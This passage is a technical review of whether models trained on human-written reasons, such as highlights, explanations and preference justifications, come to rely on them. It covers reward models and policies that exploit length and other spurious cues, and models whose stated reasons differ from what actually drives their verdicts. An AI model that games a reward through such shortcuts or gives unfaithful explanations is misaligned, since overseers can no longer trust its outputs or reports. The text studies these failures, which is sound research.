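# Do models learn the reasons humans write in their training data?

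## Human reasons as training data, and what it means to learn from them

Developers of AI systems pay people to label data. An annotator marks a film review as positive or negative, a step in a proof as right or wrong, or one chatbot answer as better than another, and training then adjusts a model until its outputs match those labels. A label doesn't show why the annotator chose it, so developers often ask for the reason as well. They hope a model trained on labels and reasons will reach its answers the way the annotator did, and will therefore stay right on material unlike its training data.

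We will use one example throughout. Someone asks a chatbot why the Moon has phases. Answer A takes 180 words and correctly explains that the Moon's orbit changes how much of its sunlit half faces us. Answer B takes 90 words and wrongly attributes the phases to the Earth's shadow, which actually causes lunar eclipses. An annotator prefers A and writes, "B is wrong about the Earth's shadow." The annotator does not mention that A is also twice as long as B.

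The practice of collecting such reasons for training goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Their starting point was credit assignment: any of thousands of features in a document might account for its label, and a learner that sees only labels needs a lot of data to work out which. So they had annotators highlight the phrases in film reviews that supported the verdict. For each highlighted phrase they made a copy of the review without it, and required the classifier to be less sure about the copy. With x for the review, v for the copy, y for the label (+1 or −1) and w for the weights the classifier puts on words, the requirement reads

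y · w · (x − v) ≥ μ

where μ is a chosen margin, and the classifier can miss it at a cost. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. In a model this simple the constraint acts directly on the thing of interest, because the highlighted words have to carry weight. A modern neural network has no single weight per word, and there the link between supplying a reason and changing what the model uses is much looser.

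### Four forms, and where each enters training

Highlighted words remain the most common way to point at evidence inside a text. In the Moon example the annotator would mark "the Earth's shadow" in answer B. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, describe a standard neural version with two parts: an extractor picks out words, and a predictor guesses the label from those words alone. The loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) adds up two kinds of error:

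loss = error on the label + (λ / n) · Σ error on word i

The sum runs over the n words of the text and penalises the extractor for picking words the annotator did not mark or skipping words the annotator marked. The setting λ controls how much the highlights count relative to the label.

Written explanations can contain information that highlighting words in the input cannot. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets with human explanations, gives the example of a race dog running "on the track" in one sentence and "around his yard" in another. The annotator labels the pair a contradiction and explains that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, a fact that appears in neither sentence. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) describes three uses for such text, as an extra input, as a constraint on which models training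 favours, or as a target that the model must learn to write. When the explanation is a target, the loss is cross-entropy, the usual one for language models, which rises as the model gives lower probability to the words of the explanation.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained their models to output a label and then an explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the label cannot have influenced it. Training on the explanation can still change the label, but only through the parameters used to produce both. Hase and Bansal looked at several earlier attempts to use explanations as targets and found that none improved task performance. They thought it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to produce coherent explanations without any effect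 on how well it does the task.

A step label is a verdict on one step of a solution, given without a reason. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had annotators mark each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral, which produced the dataset PRM800K. They then trained a process reward model to predict the mark after each step as a single token. Training raises the probability of the mark the annotator gave. The score for a whole solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. A negative mark means "incorrect or unreasonable", with no indication of which applies or why. On the Moon question, it would be a cross beside B's sentence about the shadow. The cross locates the mistake, which a verdict on the whole answer would not do, but a model can fit the crosses with any feature that tends to accompany bad steps.

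The remaining kind of human reason is the written justification of a preference, like the annotator's note on the Moon. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released what they believe to be the first open general-domain set of human-written justifications; its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has annotators write 10 to 50 words per comparison. Justifications can serve as target text in training, so that the model learns to write a comparison that ends by stating which response is better. They can also be used to compute a reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, score a model on how well its list of reasons matches the annotator's, then multiply that score by one if the final verdict is right and by zero if it is wrong. The most familiar kind of reward model is not trained on justifications at all.

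### Reward models, and the policies trained against them

A reward model stands in for the annotator. Developers cannot ask a person about every output that a chatbot produces during training, so they train a model on a limited set of human comparisons and use its scores instead. A scalar reward model returns a single number r for an answer. Its usual loss on the Moon pair, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is

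loss = −log σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The wider the gap in favour of A, the closer the loss comes to zero. The annotator's note appears nowhere in the formula. A generative reward model writes out an assessment before it gives a verdict, but developers can train that kind on the verdict alone too (outcome-only training).

The policy is the model that developers want to improve. They train it to maximize its average reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Developers can also save the compute needed for training by leaving the policy unchanged,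 sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

Suppose the reward model has learned to add one point for every 90 words, and β is 0.5. If the starting model was equally likely to give either of two answers, and one is 90 words longer, the longer one becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, regardless of what it says about the Moon.

### Why the loss cannot tell accuracy from length

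One candidate reward model might subtract c points for each factual error, while another ignores content and adds c points for every 90 words. Both score A exactly c points higher on the Moon pair, so they have the same loss, about 0.049 if c is 3 and about 0.007 if c is 5. If the better answer in every pair has one fewer error and 90 more words, the two models always have equal loss, and collecting a million more such pairs would not distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues state the general result, that many reward functions explain the same preference data whatever the sample size, and that a spurious feature can therefore be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

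The rule the model learns depends on incidental matters, such as how strongly a feature registers in the network and how easily the network can compute it. In a reward model that can use both features and starts with a weight of zero on each, training changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two answers. The two weights grow equally if length is measured in units of 90 words, but if it is measured in single words, the first update to the length weight is 90 times as large as the update to the other weight. Length is also presumably easy for the network to compute, while knowledge of lunar phases is not.

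Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built this situation on purpose. They made tiny coloured images in two classes. In one class the four corner pixels always matched and the three top-middle pixels always differed from each other; in the other class neither held. Either rule would do, and the network settled on the corners every time they restarted training. Then they added a term to the loss:

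loss = error on the label + λ · Σ ( A · sensitivity )² + a standard penalty on large weights

Here A is an annotator's map with a 1 at every part of the input that should not matter, and sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when that part changes slightly. When A marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the other rule.

Another experiment used handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit during training but was random at test time. The network's accuracy was 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Marking the patches as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, which matched the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits. This is good evidence that information about reasons can change what a model uses, at least when somebody already knows which feature is misleading and can point to it. Length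 would be awkward to mark this way because it isn't located in any particular part of an answer.

Real preference data is less tidy than the Moon example, because the shorter answer sometimes wins and a length rule then gets it wrong. *UNMASK* (2026) still found such cues when it searched automatically for shortcuts in RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences. In one of the benchmark's six subsets, nine of the ten features most strongly associated with rejected answers concerned form rather than words, mostly length and formatting. The search used only the data, so it shows which shortcuts a model could exploit, but not whether any model does.

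Testing whether a cue affects a reward model's score requires varying the cue and measuring the change. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) did this for length, using school mathematics questions. Five reward models chose between an incorrect answer and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). Length affected how often all five picked the correct answer. An older model picked it more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, picked it more often when it was concise, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. A cue can therefore count for or against an answer even if no annotator listed it.

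### Four things to keep apart

The phrase "the model learned the annotator's reason" conflates four things. The annotator's real reason is whatever led them to their judgment. The written reason, or human rationale, is what they recorded by highlighting or writing. The stated reason is what a generative model gives for its own verdict. The actual basis is the set of input features on which the model's output depends, and the only way to establish it is to change those features and see whether the output changes. For example, if cutting 90 words from answer A without making it less correct flips the verdict, then length was part of the basis, even if the model's stated reason was about the Earth's shadow.

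Laid end to end, the four have three gaps between them.

| Gap | Lies between | Experiments that can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting gap | real reason and written reason | studies of the annotators themselves |
| Agreement gap | written reason and stated reason | matching the model's list of reasons against the annotator's |
| Faithfulness gap | stated reason and actual basis | changing the features that the model cites, or fails to cite |

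The main question, whether models rely on the reasons people wrote down, involves both the agreement gap and the faithfulness gap, and some experiments address both at once. A conflict test uses items where the annotated reason and another cue favor different answers, such as a short, correct account of the Moon paired with a long one that contains a mistake. In experiments with control rationales, researchers shuffle or corrupt the reasons, retrain the model, and check whether the real reasons produced better results. These direct tests are the only option for a scalar reward model, because it outputs only a score, with no reasons.

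Measuring one of these gaps doesn't tell you the size of another. A model can repeat the annotator's point about the shadow but decide by length, or it can decide by the error but describe it badly. Wiegreffe and Marasović make a similar distinction for highlights. Overlap with human highlights measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately the explanation represents the model's decision process.

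No experiment on a model can close the reporting gap, which was visible from the start. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they didn't need to mark everything, and the annotators' averages ranged from 5 to 11 highlights per review. In four cases, one annotator highlighted a passage as grounds for a positive verdict and another marked part of the same passage as grounds for a negative one. *Modeling Annotators*, a follow-up by Zaidan and Eisner (2008), treats highlighting as a random process in which an annotator who knows the right weights picks some of the evidence to show. Assuming that annotators know the right weights is generous when they are explaining a label that someone else assigned, which Wiegreffe and Marasović report happens often. People can also be mistaken about what moved them.

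Because the record of reasons is incomplete, a feature that the annotator did not give as a reason (an unlisted cue) may still be a legitimate one for the model to depend on. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a review that contains the word "great" twice, where the annotator highlights one occurrence and the model uses the other. Zaidan and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. A classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases cut out, so the unmarked text held plenty of usable evidence.

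Length is a harder case because the extra 90 words in answer A may contain the explanation the asker wanted, and the annotator may have valued it without saying so. Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as spurious if the true quality of an answer does not depend on it once the question and all the other features are fixed. They add that length tends to be correlated with several things at once, and that preference data alone cannot fully separate their effects. A reward model that relies on length has departed from what the annotator wrote, but calling that a mistake requires further evidence, such as the model scoring a long wrong answer above a short right one.

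## Highlighted words: does directing a model's attention to them change what it uses?

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have attention weights instead of the word weights that Zaidan and colleagues could constrain. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, and every layer updates those numbers by mixing in information from other tokens. The attention weights set the proportions of the mix and add up to one, so they can be read as a ranking of which words mattered. Attention regularisation relies on that reading and trains the weights to concentrate on the words the annotator highlighted. On the Moon question, it would increase the weight on "the Earth's shadow" in answer B.

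### How the penalty works

Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, use the usual method. Their main model is BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text and bases its prediction on the marker's final representation. So they start with the last layer's attention weights from this marker to each token. A layer contains several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel, and averaging the weights over the heads gives one number per token.

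The highlights then have to be converted into numbers that also add up to one. Each highlighted token gets a 1 and every other token gets a 0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each number, then divides each result by their total. If an annotator highlights "hate" in "I hate this movie", the target is 0.475 for "hate" and 0.175 for each of the other three words.

The last step is to measure how far the model's attention is from the target and add the result to the loss:

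L = Lc + λ · Lr

Lc is the ordinary loss on the label, Lr is the distance between the two patterns, and λ is again the weight on the second term. With mean squared error as the distance, attention of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on the four words gives an Lr of about 0.022. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tried absolute error, Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), a penalty on all attention outside the highlights, and a penalty for ranking unhighlighted tokens above highlighted ones.

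How strongly this training pushes attention toward the highlights depends on details that are easy to overlook. In a long review the squared differences are tiny, so for BERT they had to multiply Lr by about 54 million to put it on the same scale as Lc before choosing λ. An average film review in their data has 489 tokens, 33 of them highlighted, and the softmax target places only about 16% of the attention on those 33. Some other researchers divide the ones and zeros by the number of highlighted tokens, which makes the target 100%.

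### Random words often do as well

Herrewijnen and colleagues used four datasets: the full-length film reviews for which Zaidan and colleagues had collected highlights, short film-review snippets, social-media posts labeled for hate speech, and online comments for or against a topic. They trained BERT and a later relative, DeBERTa, on 100, 200 or 500 examples and on the full sets. They tested the models on new text from the same source and from elsewhere, such as Yelp reviews of local businesses.

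They also added a control that earlier work lacked. For each training text, they counted the highlighted tokens, picked the same number at random (from the unhighlighted ones where possible), and applied the same penalty with the random tokens as the target. If the content of the highlights matters, the random version should do worse.

Human highlights often did no better than random words. With 500 film reviews and no penalty, BERT scored 0.74. (Scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure for each class, then averages across classes; 1 is perfect.) The Kullback–Leibler penalty raised this to 0.92 with either human highlights or random words. Human highlights scored higher under squared error, 0.92 to 0.80, but random words scored higher under absolute error, 0.92 to 0.81. With 500 snippets, BERT scored 0.85 without a penalty and between 0.86 and 0.89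 with any of the penalties, whether the words were human highlights or random.

The results look more favorable to human highlights with the smallest training sets. With 100 film reviews, BERT did better with human highlights than with random words under four of the five penalties. This result may be unreliable because, according to the appendix, the automatic search for settings sometimes chose a learning rate so low that the model barely trained.

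With 200 snippets, it chose 0.00000001 for the Kullback–Leibler penalty. BERT then scored about 0.46 with either set of words, compared with 0.84 or more under the other penalties. The appendix gives identical BERT scores for hate speech and film snippets, so one set of scores must be a copying error.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the penalty helps by adding noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise a small training set. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could learn them only by memorising. Without a penalty, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With a penalty, neither model converged, and the curves for human and random words looked much alike. A different penalty, which spreads attention evenly over the whole text, did about as well as no penalty. These results fit the noise explanation but don't establish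 it, because a penalty can slow memorising on shuffled labels and still improve results on real labels for some other reason.

### What SHAP does and does not pick up

Higher scores are weak evidence of which words a model uses, so Herrewijnen and colleagues also applied SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the tokens. It runs the model on many versions of the text with different tokens hidden, and averages how much adding each token changes the output. Methods that score tokens this way are called attribution methods.

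The AUC measures how well the scores match the highlights. It is the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted token ranks above a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, so guessing would give 0.5. For BERT with 500 snippets and the squared-error penalty, human highlights raised the AUC of the attention weights from 0.42 to 0.82. They raised the AUC of the SHAP scores only from 0.60 to 0.63, while random words raised it to 0.61.

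The appendix contains an exception. For DeBERTa on the full hate-speech set, one penalty raised the SHAP figure from 0.57 to 0.75. But the same penalty favouring random words raised it to 0.74, so the choice of words made almost no difference.

### Planted punctuation

In ordinary reviews, many words can support the right verdict, which makes it hard to tell which ones a model relies on. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore added their own cue to 25%, 50% or 75% of a set of 500 film reviews. In the altered positive reviews, they changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark, and in the altered negative ones, every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark.

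They tested the trained models on unaltered reviews and on flipped ones, where positive reviews had the question marks and negative reviews had the exclamation marks. The flipped reviews are a conflict test because their words and punctuation favour opposite verdicts. A model that ignores punctuation should score about the same on both sets.

| Model and penalty target | 25% altered: unaltered / flipped test | 50% altered: unaltered / flipped test | 75% altered: unaltered / flipped test |
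|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no penalty | 0.89 / 0.07 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 |
| BERT, human highlights | 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.07 | 0.83 / 0.01 |
| BERT, random words | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| DeBERTa, no penalty | 0.89 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.16 | 0.88 / 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, human highlights | 0.89 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.30 | 0.94 / 0.37 |
| DeBERTa, random words | 0.94 / 0.52 | 0.94 / 0.21 | 0.93 / 0.20 |

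The BERT rows use squared error and the DeBERTa rows absolute error. (DeBERTa's squared-error scores are the same to the last digit for human and random words, which looks like another slip.)

The content of the highlights clearly mattered here. When 75% of the training reviews carried the cue, BERT trained without a penalty scored 0.55 on unaltered reviews. With one penalty, it scored 0.57 using random words and 0.83 using human highlights. Human highlights also did better than random words under three of the other four penalties, and the two nearly tied under the ranking penalty. The highlights seem to have helped because they pointed at words that express a verdict on the film. Noise cannot explain the gain, since the random words supply noise too. Steering attention away from the punctuation cannot explain it either, because Herrewijnen and colleagues also kept the planted marks out of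 the random words.

The flipped scores are much less encouraging. BERT with human highlights scored 0.01, meaning that it followed the punctuation and misjudged almost every review. The highlights had taught it to use the words well enough to score 0.83 when the punctuation was uninformative, but it still followed the punctuation when the two disagreed. Even with only 25% of the reviews altered, the flipped score was just 0.27.

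DeBERTa relied less on the cue to begin with, and human highlights helped it more, raising its flipped score from 0.05 to 0.37 in the 75% condition. That is still far below its 0.94 on unaltered reviews. These scores are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of around 0.24 for the human highlights, so the exact sizes of DeBERTa's gains are uncertain. Raising λ improved the flipped scores when the targets were human highlights, which suggests that the effect was weak partly because λ was too low.

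In BERT's 75% condition, human highlights raised the score on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, but the AUC of the SHAP scores only rose from 0.54 to 0.55. A flat SHAP result is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. The flipped test is better evidence of what the model bases its predictions on.

### Why attention can move without the verdict following

Attention in the last layer is an unreliable guide to a model's reasons. The lower layers have already mixed the tokens, so the numbers stored at the position of "hate" may carry information about every other word in the sentence. A model can therefore put most of its last-layer attention on "hate" and still base its decision on something else.

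Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked for this by supervising one measure of importance and then looking at others. They trained a relative of BERT on film snippets, 15 times per setting, with a penalty on the last layer's attention. The AUC of that attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6 (on a scale of 0 to 100). The AUC barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, when they measured importance with DecompX, an attribution method that traces each token's contribution through all the layers. With ALTI, another such method, it rose slightly, from 59.0 to 64.5. In a layer-by-layer comparison, only the top layer had moved towards the highlights.

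They then switched to attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, and trained the model to reduce the loss on the label while requiring the penalty to stay below a fixed bound. This time every measure changed, and DecompX rose to 76.9. Attribution methods can evidently detect a change when it is big enough, so the lack of change they showed earlier is more informative than SHAP's result would be alone.

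But the model's F1 score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on new snippets, and by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points on four sets of reviews from elsewhere. The penalty on the last layer, which had barely changed what the model relied on, raised the average on one of those sets from 91.0 to 93.1, largely because fewer of the 15 runs went badly. Ferreira and colleagues had no random-word control, but their result is what we would expect if Herrewijnen and colleagues are right about noise.

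In both sets of experiments, researchers derived the snippets' highlights by a rule from sentiment labels that annotators had given to individual phrases. Nobody highlighted the snippets to justify a verdict, so the snippet results bear less directly on human reasons than the results from the full-length reviews.

### Highlights that leave out part of the evidence

Making a model rely on the highlights can only work if they contain the information it needs. Carton and colleagues tested whether they do by deleting the rest of the text. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, BERT was right 68% of the time with the full text and 74% with only the highlighted sentences, so on average the annotators had selected useful material and left out distractions.

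BERT answered 26% of the questions wrong from the highlights alone, and it would have answered about a quarter of those correctly with the full text, a problem that the average hides. In one example from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the claim was that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator's highlight left out the sentence that settles the matter, which says that the company belongs to the Wanda Group.

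Leaving words out also did more harm than adding irrelevant ones. The advantage on MultiRC disappeared once Carton and colleagues dropped about 40% of the highlighted tokens, while adding the same number of unhighlighted tokens reduced it much less. They used this finding to adjust training, for example by penalising missed highlights more heavily than extra ones. In the best versions, the predictor still received the whole text, with tags on the words the extractor marked as important. Accuracy rose by about 3 points on MultiRC, 1 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, though the e-SNLI gain was not statistically significant. Since the predictor could also use untagged words, these gains are weak evidence that it relied on the tagged ones.

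e-SNLI has a further trap. Its annotators received different highlighting instructions depending on the label, so the pattern of highlights can reveal the label regardless of what the words mean. A BERT model trained on highlights as well as full texts got almost everything right from the highlights alone, probably for this reason.

It would be handy to know in advance which highlights are worth training on. The obvious candidate is sufficiency, which Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, define as

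sufficiency = probability of the label given the full text − probability of the label given the highlights alone

A value near zero means that the model does about as well with the highlighted words alone as with the full text. A negative value means that it does better without the rest of the text. Kamp and colleagues computed this value for four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six datasets, and then trained each model with and without an attention penalty.

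Sufficiency did not predict where the penalty would help. For BERT the correlation had the expected sign, but it came from only six datasets and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). When Kamp and colleagues looked at individual texts, they found that the models tended, if anything, to classify correctly the texts where the highlights alone did worst. They concluded that sufficiency reflects how the surrounding text interacts with the highlights, and is a poor indicator of how much a model could learn from them.

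The penalty had mixed effects. It raised the average score in 6 to 8 of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. When Kamp and colleagues resampled the training runs, most of BERT's gains held up, but most of the other models' gains did not, and none of GPT-Neo's did. The most impressive result was for BERT on detecting arguments, where the penalty improved the score by 1% when the test topics were the same as in training and by 14% when they were new. A model that relied on the vocabulary of particular topics would show this pattern if the penalty directed it to the wording of the argument. However, the comparison was with a model trained without the penalty, and highlighting random words might have produced some of the same gain.

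### The hate-speech result, and what would reconcile the findings

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable results, in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They trained BERT on about 20,000 English posts with a squared-error penalty on a single attention head, applied only to offensive or hateful posts. Their model scored 0.539 for overlap between attention and human highlights, while the best earlier system in their comparison scored 0.222 and ordinary BERT scored 0.130.

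Comprehensiveness is a better test of reliance. It measures how much a model's confidence drops when the words that supposedly mattered are removed (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023, *REFER*). The drop was 0.417 for Eilertsen and colleagues' model, slightly less than ordinary BERT's 0.447. Their model did better on sufficiency, as it was marginally more confident with only the attended words than with the full post, but Kamp and colleagues' findings make that result hard to interpret.

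Eilertsen and colleagues also varied the weight on the penalty from 0 to 100. The overlap score rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while the classification score stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. On one measure of catching hateful posts about particular groups, their model scored 0.835 against ordinary BERT's 0.757. But in the runs with varying weights it already scored 0.817 with the penalty switched off, so most of that advantage must come from something else in their set-up. BERT has 144 attention heads, and a penalty on one of them leaves the other 143 unconstrained. Eilertsen and colleagues did not test random words in place of the highlighted ones.

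These findings conflict less than they first appear to. A penalty on attention reliably changes where the model attends, but it changes the basis of the verdict much less unless it reaches through all the layers. In that case accuracy can suffer, because the unhighlighted text also held good evidence. On ordinary data the model has often already found usable words, so the highlights add little and the gains can come from noise. Where a strong misleading cue has kept the model from using those words, as with the planted punctuation or perhaps the topic vocabulary, the highlights carry information that random words lack.

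One way around the problem is to train for reliance directly. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini use an extractor to select words for the classifier. Their loss has separate terms for matching the human highlights and for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Training on the highlights alone gave a faithfulness score of 0.72, and adding the other terms raised it to 0.88, on a scale they normalised across methods. However, the faithfulness score is itself based on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and Ferreira and colleagues showed how much a supervised measure can improve while the others stay the same.

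Someone could combine the existing experiments by applying Ferreira and colleagues' constraint across all layers to the reviews with planted punctuation, once with human highlights and once with random words, and then testing on the flipped reviews. If only the human highlights brought the score on flipped reviews close to the score on unaltered ones, the failures so far would be due to penalties that were too weak or too local. If the score on flipped reviews stayed near zero, supervising attention would be the wrong way to get a model to use an annotator's reasons, however closely its attention matched them.

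## Written explanations: does training on them teach the reasoning they contain?

Written explanations can supply facts that highlights miss. Much of the research on them uses three datasets.

The first, e-SNLI, adds explanations to SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a couple playing in the tide with their young son, and the second describes the family sitting down for dinner. The explanation for the label "contradiction" is that the family cannot be doing both at once.

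The other two, CoS-E and ECQA, explain the answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where to get a dog (a pet store, rather than a park or a rug). CoS-E came first, and its explanations are short. ECQA has longer explanations for the same questions, covering why the right option is right and why each of the others is wrong.

A developer can put the explanation in three places, and the choice determines how it could affect the answer:

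- **After the answer.** The explanation can affect the answer only indirectly, through training.
- **Before the answer.** The model writes its own explanation first and then answers with that text in view, so a good explanation can help it and a bad one can mislead it.
- **In the input.** The model reads the explanation along with the question and outputs only an answer. Somebody then has to supply an explanation for every new question too.

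### Explanations as a defence against shortcuts

In 2022, Ross and colleagues tested whether explanations placed after the answer make a model rely less on shortcuts. They used two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, language models with 140 to 774 million parameters. They did over 700 training runs, on 1,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs or 1,000 to 7,598 commonsense questions. Few later experiments are as thorough, but the models are tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

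SNLI contains many shortcuts. Unusually often, pairs that contain "sleeping", "nobody" or "cat" are labeled as contradictions, and pairs whose second sentence mostly repeats words from the first are labeled as implications. Ross and colleagues tested for reliance on such shortcuts with HANS, a set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to defeat shortcuts based on word overlap and sentence structure, and with CAD, in which people edited sentences so that the right label changed. They also selected a "hard" subset of the ordinary test data, 333 pairs in which the shortcuts point to the wrong label.

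Training on explanations made BART and GPT-2 somewhat more robust on sentence pairs when the training set was small. With larger training sets, it lowered some robustness scores for every model except BART-large. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations, however much data they had. On the commonsense questions, the larger BART and GPT-2 models generally improved with explanations, while the others tended to do worse when trained on the full set. Most of the gains on hard questions were no bigger than the standard error. Within each family, the larger model usually benefited more.

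Across all the settings, the effect of explanations on HANS correlated at only 0.27 with their effect on CAD, so these scores do not measure a single quality called robustness.

Ross and colleagues also trained models on shuffled explanations, so that each sentence pair came with the explanation for a different pair. The table gives accuracy on the hard subset after training on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | No explanations | Change with real explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
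|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 56.9 | +1.4 | −4.4 |
| BART-large | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47.6 | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| T5-large | 75.5 | −0.4 | −2.6 |

Real explanations did better than shuffled ones with all four models, although few of the individual figures are reliable, because the standard errors of the changes run from 0.5 to 3.1 points. Real explanations also did better on CAD and on ordinary test data. The one exception was HANS, where shuffled explanations beat real ones for two of the models, but scores there were between 50% and 55%, close to chance, so the exception is weak evidence. In the attention experiments, by contrast, random words often worked as well as the annotators' highlights.

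The content of the explanations therefore mattered, but possibly only because it was relevant to the input. A shuffled explanation describes different people doing different things, so training on it teaches a model to write text unrelated to the input. This control only distinguishes relevant text from irrelevant text. To distinguish good reasons from bad ones, we would want a control in which each pair comes with a flawed explanation of that same pair.

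ECQA allows a comparison that comes closer to this, because it has separate explanations of why the right option is right and why the others are wrong. After training on 1,000 questions, BART-large gained 2.2 points from explanations of the right option, but lost 4.1 points from explanations of the wrong options and 2.3 from a text that combined the two. All of these contain relevant reasoning, so a model learning to reason should gain from each. Ross and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps more when its topic matches the right answer more closely.

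They rule out length as the cause because the losses remained when they cut every explanation off at 96 tokens. But the explanations of wrong options averaged only 60 tokens, against 29 for the right option, so the cut probably left most of the difference in length. The pattern also varied with the model. GPT-2 medium gained from all the types, and most from the combined text.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

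Suppose a judge model reads the annotator's note on the Moon question, "B is wrong about the Earth's shadow", before it chooses between the two answers. It will pick A, and it could do so without knowing anything about the Moon. This problem, called leakage, is hard to avoid when the explanation is part of the input, because people naturally mention the answer when they explain it.

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) measured how often explanations give away the answer in two datasets, ECQA and CoS-E. Annotators who saw an explanation and the answer options, but not the question, picked the right answer 78% of the time with ECQA and 43% of the time with CoS-E. But the ECQA explanations were also more informative. In a second study, annotators judged that about 86% of them added background knowledge that would help someone answer, compared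 with 30% for CoS-E.

Sun and colleagues then sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand. One explanation of where to find a cheap book reads "discount shop retail shop", which only names the answer. Another reads "This word is most relevant", which doesn't name an answer. They gave the explanations as input to two versions of T5-base, one trained on questions alone and the other on questions with their CoS-E explanations.

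| Type of explanation | Share of explanations | Accuracy, trained without explanations | Accuracy, trained with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds knowledge, does not leak | 4.8% | 40.7% | 71.2% |
| Adds knowledge and leaks | 6.7% | 46.3% | 97.6% |
| Leaks only | 44.8% | 46.8% | 96.3% |
| Neither | 43.7% | 46.0% | 58.0% |

Training with explanations raised overall accuracy from 57%, for a model given none, to 78%. Most of the gain came from explanations that name the answer, so the overall increase does not show that the model learned common sense. When an explanation neither gave useful information nor leaked the answer, accuracy was 58%, about the same as with no explanations.

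The first row is the most interesting because it is the only one where the model could have used the knowledge without being told the answer. Sun and colleagues stress that including explanations for just 5% of the training questions raised accuracy on this group from 40.7% to 59.9%, a relative gain of 47%. I would not put much weight on that figure, because the group contains only 59 questions and the 40.7% comes from a model that was trained without explanations and then given them in its input. Adding them lowered that model's accuracy on the full set from 57% to 46%, so much of the gain may come from learning to handle the new format.

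QuaRTz, a dataset about physical and other everyday relationships, allows a cleaner test. Each question comes with a general statement that cannot give away the answer, such as that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. T5 scored 81.5% with statements throughout training and testing, compared with 70.9% for a model that never saw any. With statements on only 5% of the training questions, the score was 67.9%. So models can use knowledge from a text that doesn't give away the answer, but here they needed the full training set to do so.

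Testing a model without the explanations is a more direct way to check whether it has learned the reasoning. T5 trained with all the ECQA explanations scored about 97% when it could read an explanation and 38% when it could not, while the model trained on questions alone scored 57%. The model trained with explanations had learned to get the answer from the explanation instead of working it out from the question.

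The model even learned a shortcut from the explanations, because ECQA explanations always begin with the correct option. Sun and colleagues trained T5 with explanations in their original order for 30% of the questions, and it scored 97.5% on test explanations in the same order. When they shuffled the sentences of the test explanations, leaving the content intact, the score fell to 66.9%. Shuffling the sentences before training removed the problem, and they recommend doing this.

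A deployed model has no annotator to explain each new question, so Sun and colleagues also had T5 write the explanations itself. With these explanations as input, accuracy never exceeded 47%, ten points below the model that answered without explanations.

### When the model explains first

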